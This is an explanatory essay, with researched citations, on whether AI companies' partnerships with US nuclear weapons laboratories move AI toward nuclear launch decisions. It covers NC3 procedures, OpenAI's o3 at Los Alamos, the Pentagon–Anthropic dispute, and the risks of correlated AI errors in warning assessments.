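# Whether AI companies' work with nuclear weapons laboratories moves AI toward launch decisions

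## Who builds nuclear weapons, who commands them, and what AI companies do for the laboratories

OpenAI and other AI companies now supply models or expertise to the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear warheads. Does this work bring AI closer to the decision to launch them?

Public debate tends to conflate weapons research, decision support and launch authority, which have little to do with each other day to day. Weapons research examines the warheads themselves, with questions such as how their materials age, whether an old design would still work, and how to make a part more cheaply. Decision support covers systems that collect, filter, summarise or rank information and options for a human who decides. Launch authority is the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone holds it.

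Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, connects the president to the weapons. It comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says the US system has more than 250 components, which the military added piecemeal from the 1950s onward. The system has to satisfy an "always/never" rule. If the president orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These demands are in tension because whatever makes a force quick to fire also leaves less time to catch a mistake.

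### From the first warning to the launch crews

Planners built NC3 mainly around one scenario, a surprise missile attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes that scenario step by step, based partly on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces.

Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile launch. They pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once and pass the data to ground stations, which alert STRATCOM in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

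Officers then have to work out whether the warning is real. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, describes how. Staff combine the sensor reports with intelligence and call the sensor sites to confirm what the automated displays show. They look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a fault in one should not be mistaken for an attack. The final assessment also includes the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might act before the radars have provided any data.

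The president receives advice through an emergency conference, which normally starts with lower-ranking officers and adds more senior people as the warning becomes more certain. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief him on the strike options. Planners prepare these long in advance by turning presidential guidance into lists of targets and matching weapons to them, and lawyers review the result. A summary of the options is kept in the "Black Book", inside the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. One former aide likened it to a Denny's breakfast menu. STRATCOM can draw up a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because the planning and legal review take time.

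The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He need not consult anyone or choose one of the prepared options, and he can also choose to wait. According to the *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the president's military advisers must transmit and implement his order. Knight-Boyle notes that officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, though this leaves a great deal to individual judgement.

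Next the command centre has to confirm that the caller is the president. He reads a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which only proves his identity. He does not carry the codes that fire the missiles. The centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

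Crews compare the authentication codes with codes from their own safes. For land-based intercontinental missiles, each squadron of 50 has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse. These missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

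According to Cortino and Murphy, the Soviet Union had a missile by 1957 that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and that flight time still limits how long a president has to respond to an attack. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes between the president's first notification and the point where waiting puts the ability to respond at risk. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. He starts with the full thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and to get US missiles out of their silos before the incoming ones land, leaving only the time to weigh options. The two figures seem to measure slightly different things. Both apply only when an attack is under way. If the president himself raises the idea of a nuclear strike with no missiles in the air, he has no such deadline,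 and the officers who take his call can ask questions.

### Builders and commanders

No one from a weapons laboratory takes part in that sequence. The laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain the warheads, but they answer to the Department of Energy, while the Pentagon would fire the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces, the Pentagon modernises the missiles, submarines and bombers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, runs the programmes that modernise the warheads. The Pentagon is also responsible for NC3. After a review in 2018, the then defence secretary, Jim Mattis, made STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject.

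The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body, coordinates the Pentagon's delivery systems with the NNSA's warheads. Launch messages also involve the laboratories' work, because some of the codes unlock the warheads they develop. But the laboratories have no part in assessing a warning or advising the president.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* treats AI models of warhead ageing as largely internal to the Energy Department and as less operationally risky than AI in decision support or in early warning, where sensors already use simpler forms of AI. A bad model of ageing plutonium could mislead a scientist, who would have months to find the error. The memo names one danger on the laboratory side, that a poorly secured model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons.

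### What OpenAI supplies to Los Alamos

AI companies also work directly for the US military, but the agreement that prompted much of the worry about nuclear weapons is with the Energy Department's laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer built around Nvidia chips. These are reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The laboratory said from the start that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it.

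OpenAI published its own account, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the same day. It begins with uses few people would object to, including treating disease, protecting the power grid and high-energy physics, and mentions nuclear weapons later. The company describes the laboratories' nuclear programme as one of "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide", and calls this use "highly consequential". It promises "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

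That promise is weaker than it sounds, because the announcement doesn't specify the criteria for the review, who conducts it, whether OpenAI could block a use it disliked, or whether the results will be published. The contract may settle all this, but the public has only the one sentence.

In May 2025 OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos under armed guard, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned in training. With the weights on site, the laboratory can run the model on its own computers, which have no connection to the wider internet. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, remains the fullest account. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory for it that January.

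On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to the classified network and was running o3. The laboratory named two tasks, studying how plutonium ages and developing guardrails against biological threats, and mentioned other pressing areas of national security research without specifying them. In the same announcement the NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, said the agency as a whole was already using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better.

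Vox reports that the laboratories use simulations to find out whether ageing warheads would still work, because the United States has carried out no nuclear tests since 1992. They check the simulations against records of the more than 1,000 tests carried out between 1945 and 1992, and those records now also serve as training data for AI. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, described the simulations as giving a weapon a chosen "disease" and then blowing it up a thousand different ways. Most of that work presumably runs on conventional physics code, with o3 as an assistant, since scientists at the three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktops much as they would with any chatbot. Grider said he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

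The laboratory's AI work is not limited to maintenance. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI analysis of the classified data might lead to a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or to components that are cheaper and easier to manufacture. This is ordinary weapons research, and it goes well beyond OpenAI's language about reducing the risk of war and securing materials. Critics are right that OpenAI's model helps the United States keep and improve its nuclear weapons, but showing that it helps anyone decide to fire them would require different evidence. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, rejected that idea ("They think we're building Skynet"). He is not a neutral witness, but every task his colleagues described is consistent with his denial.

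### Anthropic, the Genesis Mission and the next machines

In Anthropic's work with the NNSA, the agency mostly helps the company, using its knowledge of weapons to help test Anthropic's model. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that Anthropic began a classified collaboration with the NNSA and the Energy Department in April 2024, which has evaluated how Claude 3.7 Sonnet performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses there. Such tests address the worry that a chatbot might help someone build a bomb. Only people with access to weapons secrets can tell whether its answers are dangerous. The NNSA now leads part of the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk.

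The Genesis Mission is much larger than either arrangement. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge of building an AI platform for research with universities and private companies. Vox gave its budget as $320 million. By July 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) described it as a $5 billion programme in which the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

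The department has also published 26 "challenges" for Genesis, and Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would use AI to search decades of test results, some still in handwritten notes and on film. Another would automate the scheduling and live diagnostics of experiments that X-ray mock warhead materials as they implode, and a third would speed the handoff from weapons design to production. Others deal with nuclear forensics and detecting illicit nuclear material.

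One challenge would combine data from sensors, simulations and intelligence to detect and respond to nuclear or radiological attacks, which brings it closer to NC3 than anything in the OpenAI agreement. The word "radiological" suggests smuggled devices and dirty bombs more than missiles, and the magazine places the challenge among those about protecting people. But combining sensor data to judge whether an attack is happening is very close to what NORAD does. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told the magazine that nobody in government is proposing to let AI decide whether to launch. He was more concerned about using AI to evaluate possible attacks, because many people wrongly treat it as an oracle that tells the truth.

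As of late 2026, Venado is still the only machine at the laboratories that officials have publicly tied to OpenAI's models, and neither they nor Vox have named a successor to o3. Moving Venado to classified use cut off a number of unclassified projects, which is a large part of why Los Alamos wanted two new computers, Mission and Vision. One will serve weapons research and the other less sensitive science. Vox expected them in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) said in July that only a first test server would arrive that summer, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The agency wants the machines to run both conventional simulations and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of tasks by themselves.

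None of the tasks that OpenAI, Los Alamos and the NNSA have announced for these partnerships involves missile warning, the choice of targets or the transmission of launch orders. The Genesis challenge on detecting attacks comes closest, but it does not mention NC3. Saltini and colleagues nonetheless think it highly likely that advanced AI is already entering NC3, and they cite the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as part of their evidence, although neither company describes its agreement as covering NC3 work. The announcements cannot rule out such work, because Venado is on a classified network and the phrase "other pressing national security research areas" is too vague to exclude it.

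## The argument that laboratory work leads to command and control

Some press coverage of the January 2025 agreement treated it as a step toward AI control of nuclear weapons. Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI Strikes Deal With US Government to Use Its AI*, opened with the plot of *The Terminator*. He wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI could ensure that its chatbots would not "leak the nuclear codes or trigger the next nuclear war", and called it a precarious moment to hand "any amount of control over nuclear weapons to a busted AI system". Valverde (2025) wrote in *AI’s Growing Role in Nuclear Industry Sparks Security Concerns* that the deal brings "an era of automation into the most critical domain for global security".

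Other outlets were calmer. Most of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* is the laboratory's list of uses, beginning with disease, despite the alarming headline. IFLScience's *OpenAI and Los Alamos Lab Will Use AI for Nuclear Weapon Security* described the plan as "more complicated than using ChatGPT to make decisions on nuclear strategy".

OpenAI's announcement gave its models no control over any weapon, and Tangermann does not explain how a model at Los Alamos would come to affect a launch. An argument that does explain it would need these premises:

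1. The partnerships put commercial AI models inside the nuclear weapons complex.
2. Once the models are there, their use in NC3 becomes more likely.
3. Their use in NC3 erodes human control over launch.

AI companies' models are certainly inside the nuclear weapons complex. Besides o3 on Venado, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced access for about 10,000 Livermore staff and named nuclear deterrence among the fields it would support. Whether machine advice weakens human control is a separate question about how people behave under time pressure. The remaining step in the argument is that work in the laboratories leads to use in NC3.

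Few named experts or groups argue that laboratory work leads to command and control. Saltini and colleagues come closest, since they count the agreements as evidence that AI is entering NC3. *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, in the journalist-written newsletter Angry Planet, discusses the Los Alamos deal alongside a 2024 speech in which General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, praised AI's value for deterrence. But the journalist does not claim a connection, and asks, among other questions, whether Los Alamos uses language models in defence work at all.

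People who live near the laboratories have other worries, which would apply even if AI were never used in NC3. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, warns that an AI summary could miss a hazard in a building full of explosives and radioactive material, and that public oversight could fail to keep up with faster weapons work. *Letter to the Editor*, which Livermore resident Ziomek wrote to a local newspaper, adds the fear of a new arms race.

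### Reusing a model that already has clearance

Getting a language model approved by security officials and installed on a classified network takes a lot of work. Now that Los Alamos has done this for o3, another part of the nuclear establishment could copy the arrangement with less effort, or at least cite it as a precedent.

The military did not need the precedent, though. A Washington Post article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first major AI company to strike a deal for work on classified military networks. Amazon, which had been building secure cloud systems for the intelligence agencies since 2013, later invested billions in Anthropic. Palantir, a defence software contractor, then offered Claude on systems used by military and spy agencies.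 All this happened before OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement. Anthropic's classified testing with the NNSA began before the military deal, in April 2024, but the Post does not say it played any part in that deal.

For OpenAI, the laboratory work came first. Its model was running on Venado in August 2025, before the Pentagon extended its own OpenAI contract to classified networks in 2026, and that experience may have helped OpenAI get the extension.

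A security approval also doesn't show that a model is reliable enough for command and control. It deals with leaks and intruders, and a model that gives wrong answers can pass. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies like OpenAI sell, should meet the same assurance standards as other safety-critical and defence systems, and that current practice is heading for a "race to the bottom". An official might well assume that a model cleared for secret data is reliable enough for missile warning, but he could make that mistake about Claude on Palantir's platform just as easily as about o3 on Venado.

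Laboratory work might also teach a model something useful to NC3. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the laboratories can offer refined datasets and detailed simulations of nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects. Most of this would not help an officer tell a missile from a sensor fault, but the material on weapons effects could help strike planners, who need to know what a warhead does to a target before they assign one to it. Better estimates could improve the war plans, but planners could use those estimates without using the model that helped produce them.

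Sandia's work comes physically closest to a launch because the laboratory develops permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper, describes the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons as a shared task of the Pentagon and the NNSA. So the weapons complex helps enforce the "never" half of the always/never rule. If an AI tool introduced a flaw into a lock, the warhead might fail to arm on a valid order, or a thief might be able to use the warhead more easily. Either failure would be very serious but would not change who decides to launch, because the lock checks a code after the president has decided. None of the AI tasks that Los Alamos or OpenAI has described involves these locks.

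### Shared staff and joint bodies

The laboratories and the military also share people and committees, such as the Nuclear Weapons Council. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control director who now works at Sandia, spoke on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. An OpenAI researcher with a security clearance, or anyone else who has seen o3 do well on plutonium work, could recommend the model to someone at U.S. Strategic Command in Omaha.

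STRATCOM also wants AI. Hays quotes General Cotton's March 2025 testimony that the command would use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton said STRATCOM needed data scientists with AI expertise and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. The weapons laboratories are among the few places that have both. Hays also complains that responsibility for NC3 remains split among too many organisations, which presumably means a new tool could be adopted through more than one of them.

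A recommendation takes effect only if someone with authority over NC3 accepts it. The Federation of American Scientists names Pentagon offices and STRATCOM for managing AI there, and the NNSA cannot install anything in a command centre by itself. Some of the laboratories' interest in the subject is defensive. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists the use of AI to disrupt command and control among the threats that groups in government, the laboratories and think tanks study.

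This route is hard to rule out because a conversation between two cleared officials leaves no public record, but the lack of a record also makes it weak evidence that laboratory work leads to command and control. The critics have not named a project that moved from a laboratory to NC3 in this way, and Cotton was already promoting AI for deterrence in 2024, before o3 was available at Los Alamos.

### Companies that relax their limits

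A third version of the argument is that once a company gets used to nuclear weapons research, it may find later military requests easier to accept.

AI companies have relaxed their limits on military use. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025).

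The announcement gave few details. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. All four agreements provided for information to flow both ways, and the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

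The companies were also to tell the Pentagon what risks they expected from their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessors instead. Her objection applies to any military use of these models, nuclear or otherwise.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses.

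By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had published almost no details of the contracts.

This is the most convincing route to command and control, but it doesn't depend on work with the laboratories. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use before it agreed to put its models on Venado, so the Los Alamos deal looks more like a result of the looser policy than a cause of it. The Pentagon, which is responsible for nuclear command, control and communications, also now buys directly from the AI companies.

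### The missile question put to Anthropic

Traditional arms makers rarely argue with the military. In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating repeats a joke from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, that if the Pentagon asked Lockheed for a Death Star, the company would ask how big. AI companies, however, sometimes have their own ideas about how the military should use their products, and Anthropic's ideas led to an open fight.

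Anthropic barred two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that today's systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. During the talks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles headed for the United States.

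Accounts of the exchange differ. Albergotti's Semafor article, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), places it in early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Washington Post, which credits Semafor with reporting the meeting first, places it in January 2026 and describes a single intercontinental missile and a nuclear strike. Its source, a defence official, described Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work something out.

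Anthropic told both outlets that this account of Amodei's answer was "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Michael later gave his own account on a podcast, according to a March 2026 report in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. He recalled that Anthropic offered an exception for a scenario in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and then another for drone swarms. He objected to having to ask each time, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Amodei may still have first given the clumsy answer that officials describe, but Michael's account supports Anthropic's that the company was willing to let Claude help shoot down missiles.

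Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms in late February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for foreign adversaries. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the "all lawful" wording, which makes the content of the law matter much more, and members of Congress soon introduced bills. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, began reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. In this case, at least, the Pentagon's decisions influenced the Energy Department, whereas the critics fear influence in the opposite direction.

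The "nuclear" hypothetical concerned shooting down a missile, although headlines made the dispute sound like one about launch authority. An interceptor is meant to destroy an incoming object, and if the computer mistakes a harmless object in space for a threat, the usual result is a wasted interceptor. A nuclear launch kills people on the ground, invites retaliation and needs an order from the president. Michael made a similar point when he called autonomous defence low-risk "because it's in space". A senior defence official told the Post that a human would stay in the loop on any decision to use nuclear weapons.

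The two acts are connected, however. Keating warns in the Lawfare podcast that planning for missile defence can be escalatory. The satellites and radars that guide a defence also supply the warning that reaches the president, so an AI system that misreads a track could cause errors in both the defence and the warning. Missile defence may also sometimes begin before the missiles are launched.

### Who is bringing AI to Strategic Command

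Pentagon planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw's June 2026 article in The New Republic, argues that AI makes such strikes more tempting by making the intelligence behind them look so good. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, has said it will include left-of-launch counterattacks. An AI system that helped choose targets for these attacks could help start a nuclear war even if it had no access to US launch codes.

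Boguslaw is as worried about AI in nuclear command as any of the critics, but the evidence he found in government documents, contracting records and job advertisements concerns STRATCOM and its contractors rather than the laboratories. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer at STRATCOM to make command and control less complex. Lockheed Martin advertised for a research engineer at STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska to work AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. DEFCON AI, another contractor, wanted someone who knew STRATCOM's programmes well enough to model its plans and decisions.

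He also describes Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. In 2023 its software made about 32,000 predictions, of which 25,000 were correct. That 78 percent accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Rhombus says its software once helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it could have been mistaken for it.

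The weapons laboratories do not appear in these records. Their absence is the strongest evidence against the critics' second premise. However, a job advertisement shows what a contractor hopes to build, and classified laboratory work would not appear in one. Boguslaw was also following STRATCOM's suppliers and did not set out to test whether laboratory work leads to command and control.

Commercial models could still reach STRATCOM through those suppliers. Open Nuclear Network's *AI and Nuclear Strategy under Trump 2.0* notes that in late 2024 Meta offered its language models to Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. These deals were for conventional warfare, but the analysis points out that conventional and nuclear systems are closely related. Lockheed's office in Nebraska is a better starting point than Venado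 for a critic who wants to show how a chatbot might get into NC3.

AI would very probably reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without the laboratory partnerships. If the Energy Department cancelled all of them, US Strategic Command would still want AI and the contractors would still be hiring. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The partnerships might speed up AI's adoption in NC3 a little by making AI near nuclear weapons seem normal, but nobody has measured such an effect.

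A dangerous mistake can begin outside a nuclear system. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

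Bob Webster's denial that Los Alamos is building Skynet is believable, but he can speak only for his laboratory's weapons work. He does not run STRATCOM and cannot say what its contractors will install. He was also rejecting the film scenario, in which a machine seizes the weapons. Keating heard similar assurances from former STRATCOM commanders, and he told Anderson that this "isn't really the issue". He worries more about a president or general who gets all his information from AI. Critics would need specific evidence to connect that worry to Los Alamos, such as a STRATCOM planning tool built on a model that the laboratory had adapted, or a laboratory AI team assigned to missile warning.

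## Whether AI advice can shift a decision that a human makes

Nobody with influence over US nuclear policy seems to want a machine that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes "a misleading caricature" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. If AI in NC3 weakens human control, as the critics' third premise requires, it must do so while a person still gives the order.

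An AI system might, for example, compare the strike options in the Black Book and recommend to the STRATCOM commander the one that best fits the president's aims. Or it might filter sensor data and intelligence reports and give the officers who brief the president a summary of whatever looks important.

Filtering data is probably harder to guard against than recommending an action, though it sounds more modest. An officer who receives a recommendation knows that it is advice and can ask for the reasons. When a president hears that the satellites and the radar agree, he and his advisers may not know that software chose which data to show. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation for the president. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the president would have only the machine's output to go on. Lin also finds it unclear whether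 official promises to keep a human in the loop cover the assessment of warnings and advice on targets, or only the final decision.

### What Strategic Command wants

STRATCOM's commanders want AI for decision support and say that humans will still make the decisions. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton said that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage" and that superiority in AI helps integrate conventional and nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). In March 2025 he told the Senate that AI would speed up decisions but stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

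His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, put the stakes higher, saying that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports. Sensing and analysis involve filtering, and planning comes close to recommending, so his list covers both roles. He also wants AI that "preserves human judgment". At STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium, he named integrating AI and autonomous systems as one of the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside modernising NC3, Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports. That wording leaves open how much of the AI would go into NC3 itself.

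NC3 already has some automation, in the early-warning sensors and the displays that staff check with the sensor sites. It is harder to tell how far newer systems have got. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They now say nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work is cybersecurity for NC3.

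The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees AI integration as already under way, but it includes intelligence analysis and cyber operations in that, while Shanahan was writing about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) itself. He considered indirect integration, through the systems around NC3, "all but certain".

### How software outside NC3 could mislead a president

Shanahan worries most about those surrounding systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of ordinary networks, sensors and intelligence tools feed or could feed into them. An analyst might use a language model for an assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons. Someone could then fold that assessment into a broader one that ends up in a nuclear briefing, by which time nobody remembers that a model was used. Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence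 analysis that supports nuclear decisions. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that inform nuclear options.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make such errors harder to catch. Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. An adversary could also exploit this bias with forged recordings of political leaders or false data aimed at the warning system.

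The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI might speed up a crisis so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. It is unclear what meaningful human control would then be. The group wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out independent "fail-safe" reviews and to extend them to AI. These reviews look for ways that a weapon could go off by accident or without authorization.

In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real. A realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so better analysis of that data does not help detect the error. Someone has to check another source, for instance by phoning a radar site and asking what is on the screen.

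Even so, Shanahan expects AI to be "highly valuable" in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery, and lists these among the uses that may carry minimal risk. Most of what Los Alamos says it does with o3 falls into these categories.

### Two reports from one model

The numbers in this example do not describe any real warning system. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, and that a system flags 99% of real attacks but also flags 1% of harmless alerts.

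Suppose 100 out of a million alerts are real attacks, and a system flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless alerts. Most people would call this system 99% accurate, but only 99 of the 10,098 alerts it flags, just under 1%, are real attacks.

If a second system with the same error rates checks the flagged alerts, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it confirms 98 of the real attacks and only about 100 of the false alarms. Two positive reports therefore make an attack about 50% likely, and a third independent one would raise that to 99%. This is why the Pentagon wants agreement between two kinds of sensor.

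If both reports come from the same model with the same errors, the second adds no information. It confirms all 9,999 false alarms along with the 99 real attacks, so the probability of a real attack stays at 1%. A general who believed the two reports were independent would tell the president that the odds of a real attack were even when they were about a hundred to one against.

Even partial overlap weakens the evidence from two matching reports. If the second system repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms, both systems will report about 1,000 of the same false alarms, and the probability of an attack after two matching reports will be about 9% instead of 50%.

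Keeping AI out of the sensors would not fully solve this. Even if the satellite and the radar are independent, an error in a single language model that summarises both for the briefing can make them appear to agree.

### The case for limited use

The same arithmetic shows how AI could help. If a better model cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and still caught 99% of attacks, false alarms per million alerts would fall from 9,999 to about 1,000. After a single report, the probability of an attack would then be about 9%. That is a large improvement, though a second independent sensor does much more. It would be hard to prove that a model had reached this accuracy, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from and developers would have to train and test on simulations.

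AI might also save time. Lin says it could resolve conflicting signals faster, but could also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. Lewis estimated that a president has two or three minutes at best to weigh his options. If software confirmed an attack one minute sooner, and the president got that minute, he would have a third to a half more time. But he might not get it. Cotton wanted AI to accelerate decisions, which could just as well mean expecting everyone to decide sooner.

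Shanahan accepts that AI could stabilize relations between nuclear powers by improving early warning and helping to verify arms control agreements. But he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

Lin would assess the risk of each use separately. He considers a use lower-risk if little is at stake, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate the system when it fails. Predicting which missile parts are about to wear out does well on these tests, and planning a cruise missile's flight path before any war mostly does too. Deciding whether an attack is under way does badly on nearly all of them. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some places, such as guarding access to the weapons.

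Lin also points out that the danger depends on the nuclear forces as well as the software. A president might feel he had to launch silo-based missiles on warning, before incoming warheads destroyed them. Without those missiles, a false warning would be less dangerous, whether or not AI had produced it. Lin does not say whether the United States should give them up.

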